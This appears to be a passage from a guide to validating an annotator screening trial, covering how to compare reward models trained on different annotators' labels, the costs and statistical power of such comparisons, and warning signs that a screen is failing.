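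The company should also compare adding the reasoning test with lengthening the trial. Trial items take six minutes each, so a 30-minute reasoning test takes as long as five more items. Those five items would raise a 50-item trial's correlation from .35 to about .36. The reasoning test's gain is also small but slightly larger, so it is a slightly better use of applicants' time here.

As with a biographical questionnaire, the company should keep the weights fixed and check them on its next group of applicants before changing how it hires.

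### Comparing reward models

Audits check individual labels, but the company wants a better reward model. To test directly whether high scorers' labels produce one, it can have high scorers and low scorers label the same pairs of responses, then train one reward model on each group's labels, keeping the rest of the training identical. A separate panel judges new pairs that neither model has seen, and the company counts how often each model prefers the response the panel chose.

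At $2 a label, having both groups label 5,000 pairs costs $20,000. If five people judge each new pair, the panel costs $10 per pair. Suppose the models match the panel on 72% and 70% of 1,000 new pairs and differ from each other on 15% of them. The 95% interval for the two-point gap runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the models might be equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, the panel would need to judge about 2,900 pairs, costing $29,000.

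The real gap may be much smaller. In the earlier example, people who passed were right on 74% of items and people who failed were right on 71%. Reversing about 7% of the better group's labels at random would produce the same difference. Wu found that reversing 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. If the loss is proportional to the share of labels reversed, the two models would differ by about 0.6 points, and detecting that would take roughly 33,000 pairs and $330,000. The comparison is more practical for extreme groups, such as the top and bottom tenth of applicants, or for subjects in which low scorers make the same mistake.

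Chance differences between people and between training runs can also produce a gap. The company should use dozens of annotators in each group and train several models on each set of labels. It can then randomly split all the annotators into two groups and repeat the comparison. If random groups often produce a two-point gap, the original gap is weak evidence that the trial works.

A large study that finds no gap suggests that the company could lower the pass mark, or spend less on testing and buy more labels. The same result from a small study isn't enough to justify either decision.

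The result also depends on who is on the panel. In the dialect example, a panel that matched the applicant pool as a whole would tend to favor a model that kept the African American English, while a panel of people who had passed the test would tend to favor one that rewrote it. The panel, like an audit key, therefore has to fit the purpose of the labels. Its members also shouldn't have written the trial key.

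### Signs that a screen is failing

A company can notice some problems without waiting for a full study. If nearly everyone who passes has an almost perfect score, the trial can no longer distinguish good annotators from excellent ones. Someone whose true accuracy is .90 has only about an 11% chance of getting at least 48 of 50 items right, and someone at .80 has about a 0.1% chance. If half the people who pass score that high, the items may be too easy, the key may have leaked, or applicants may be using a chatbot.

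Suppose the average trial score also climbs from 38 to 43 over several months, but new annotators' audited accuracy stays at 74%. The company can give half of its next applicants new items of the same difficulty. If applicants average 38 on the new items and 43 on the old ones, the old items have probably leaked. If both halves average 43, better chatbots or general coaching are more likely causes. The company should also give new annotators some of the audit items that earlier ones labeled, to check whether the work has become harder.

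The most serious warning sign is a correlation that disappears when new judges write the audit key, which suggests that the trial was selecting people who shared the original judges' habits. But a careless new key would also lower the correlation, so the company should have two new groups of judges label the audit items separately. If the new groups agree with each other but not with the original judges, the original key is probably the problem. If the new groups disagree with each other, the items may have no settled answer, and the company should clarify its guidelines before deciding whether the trial works.
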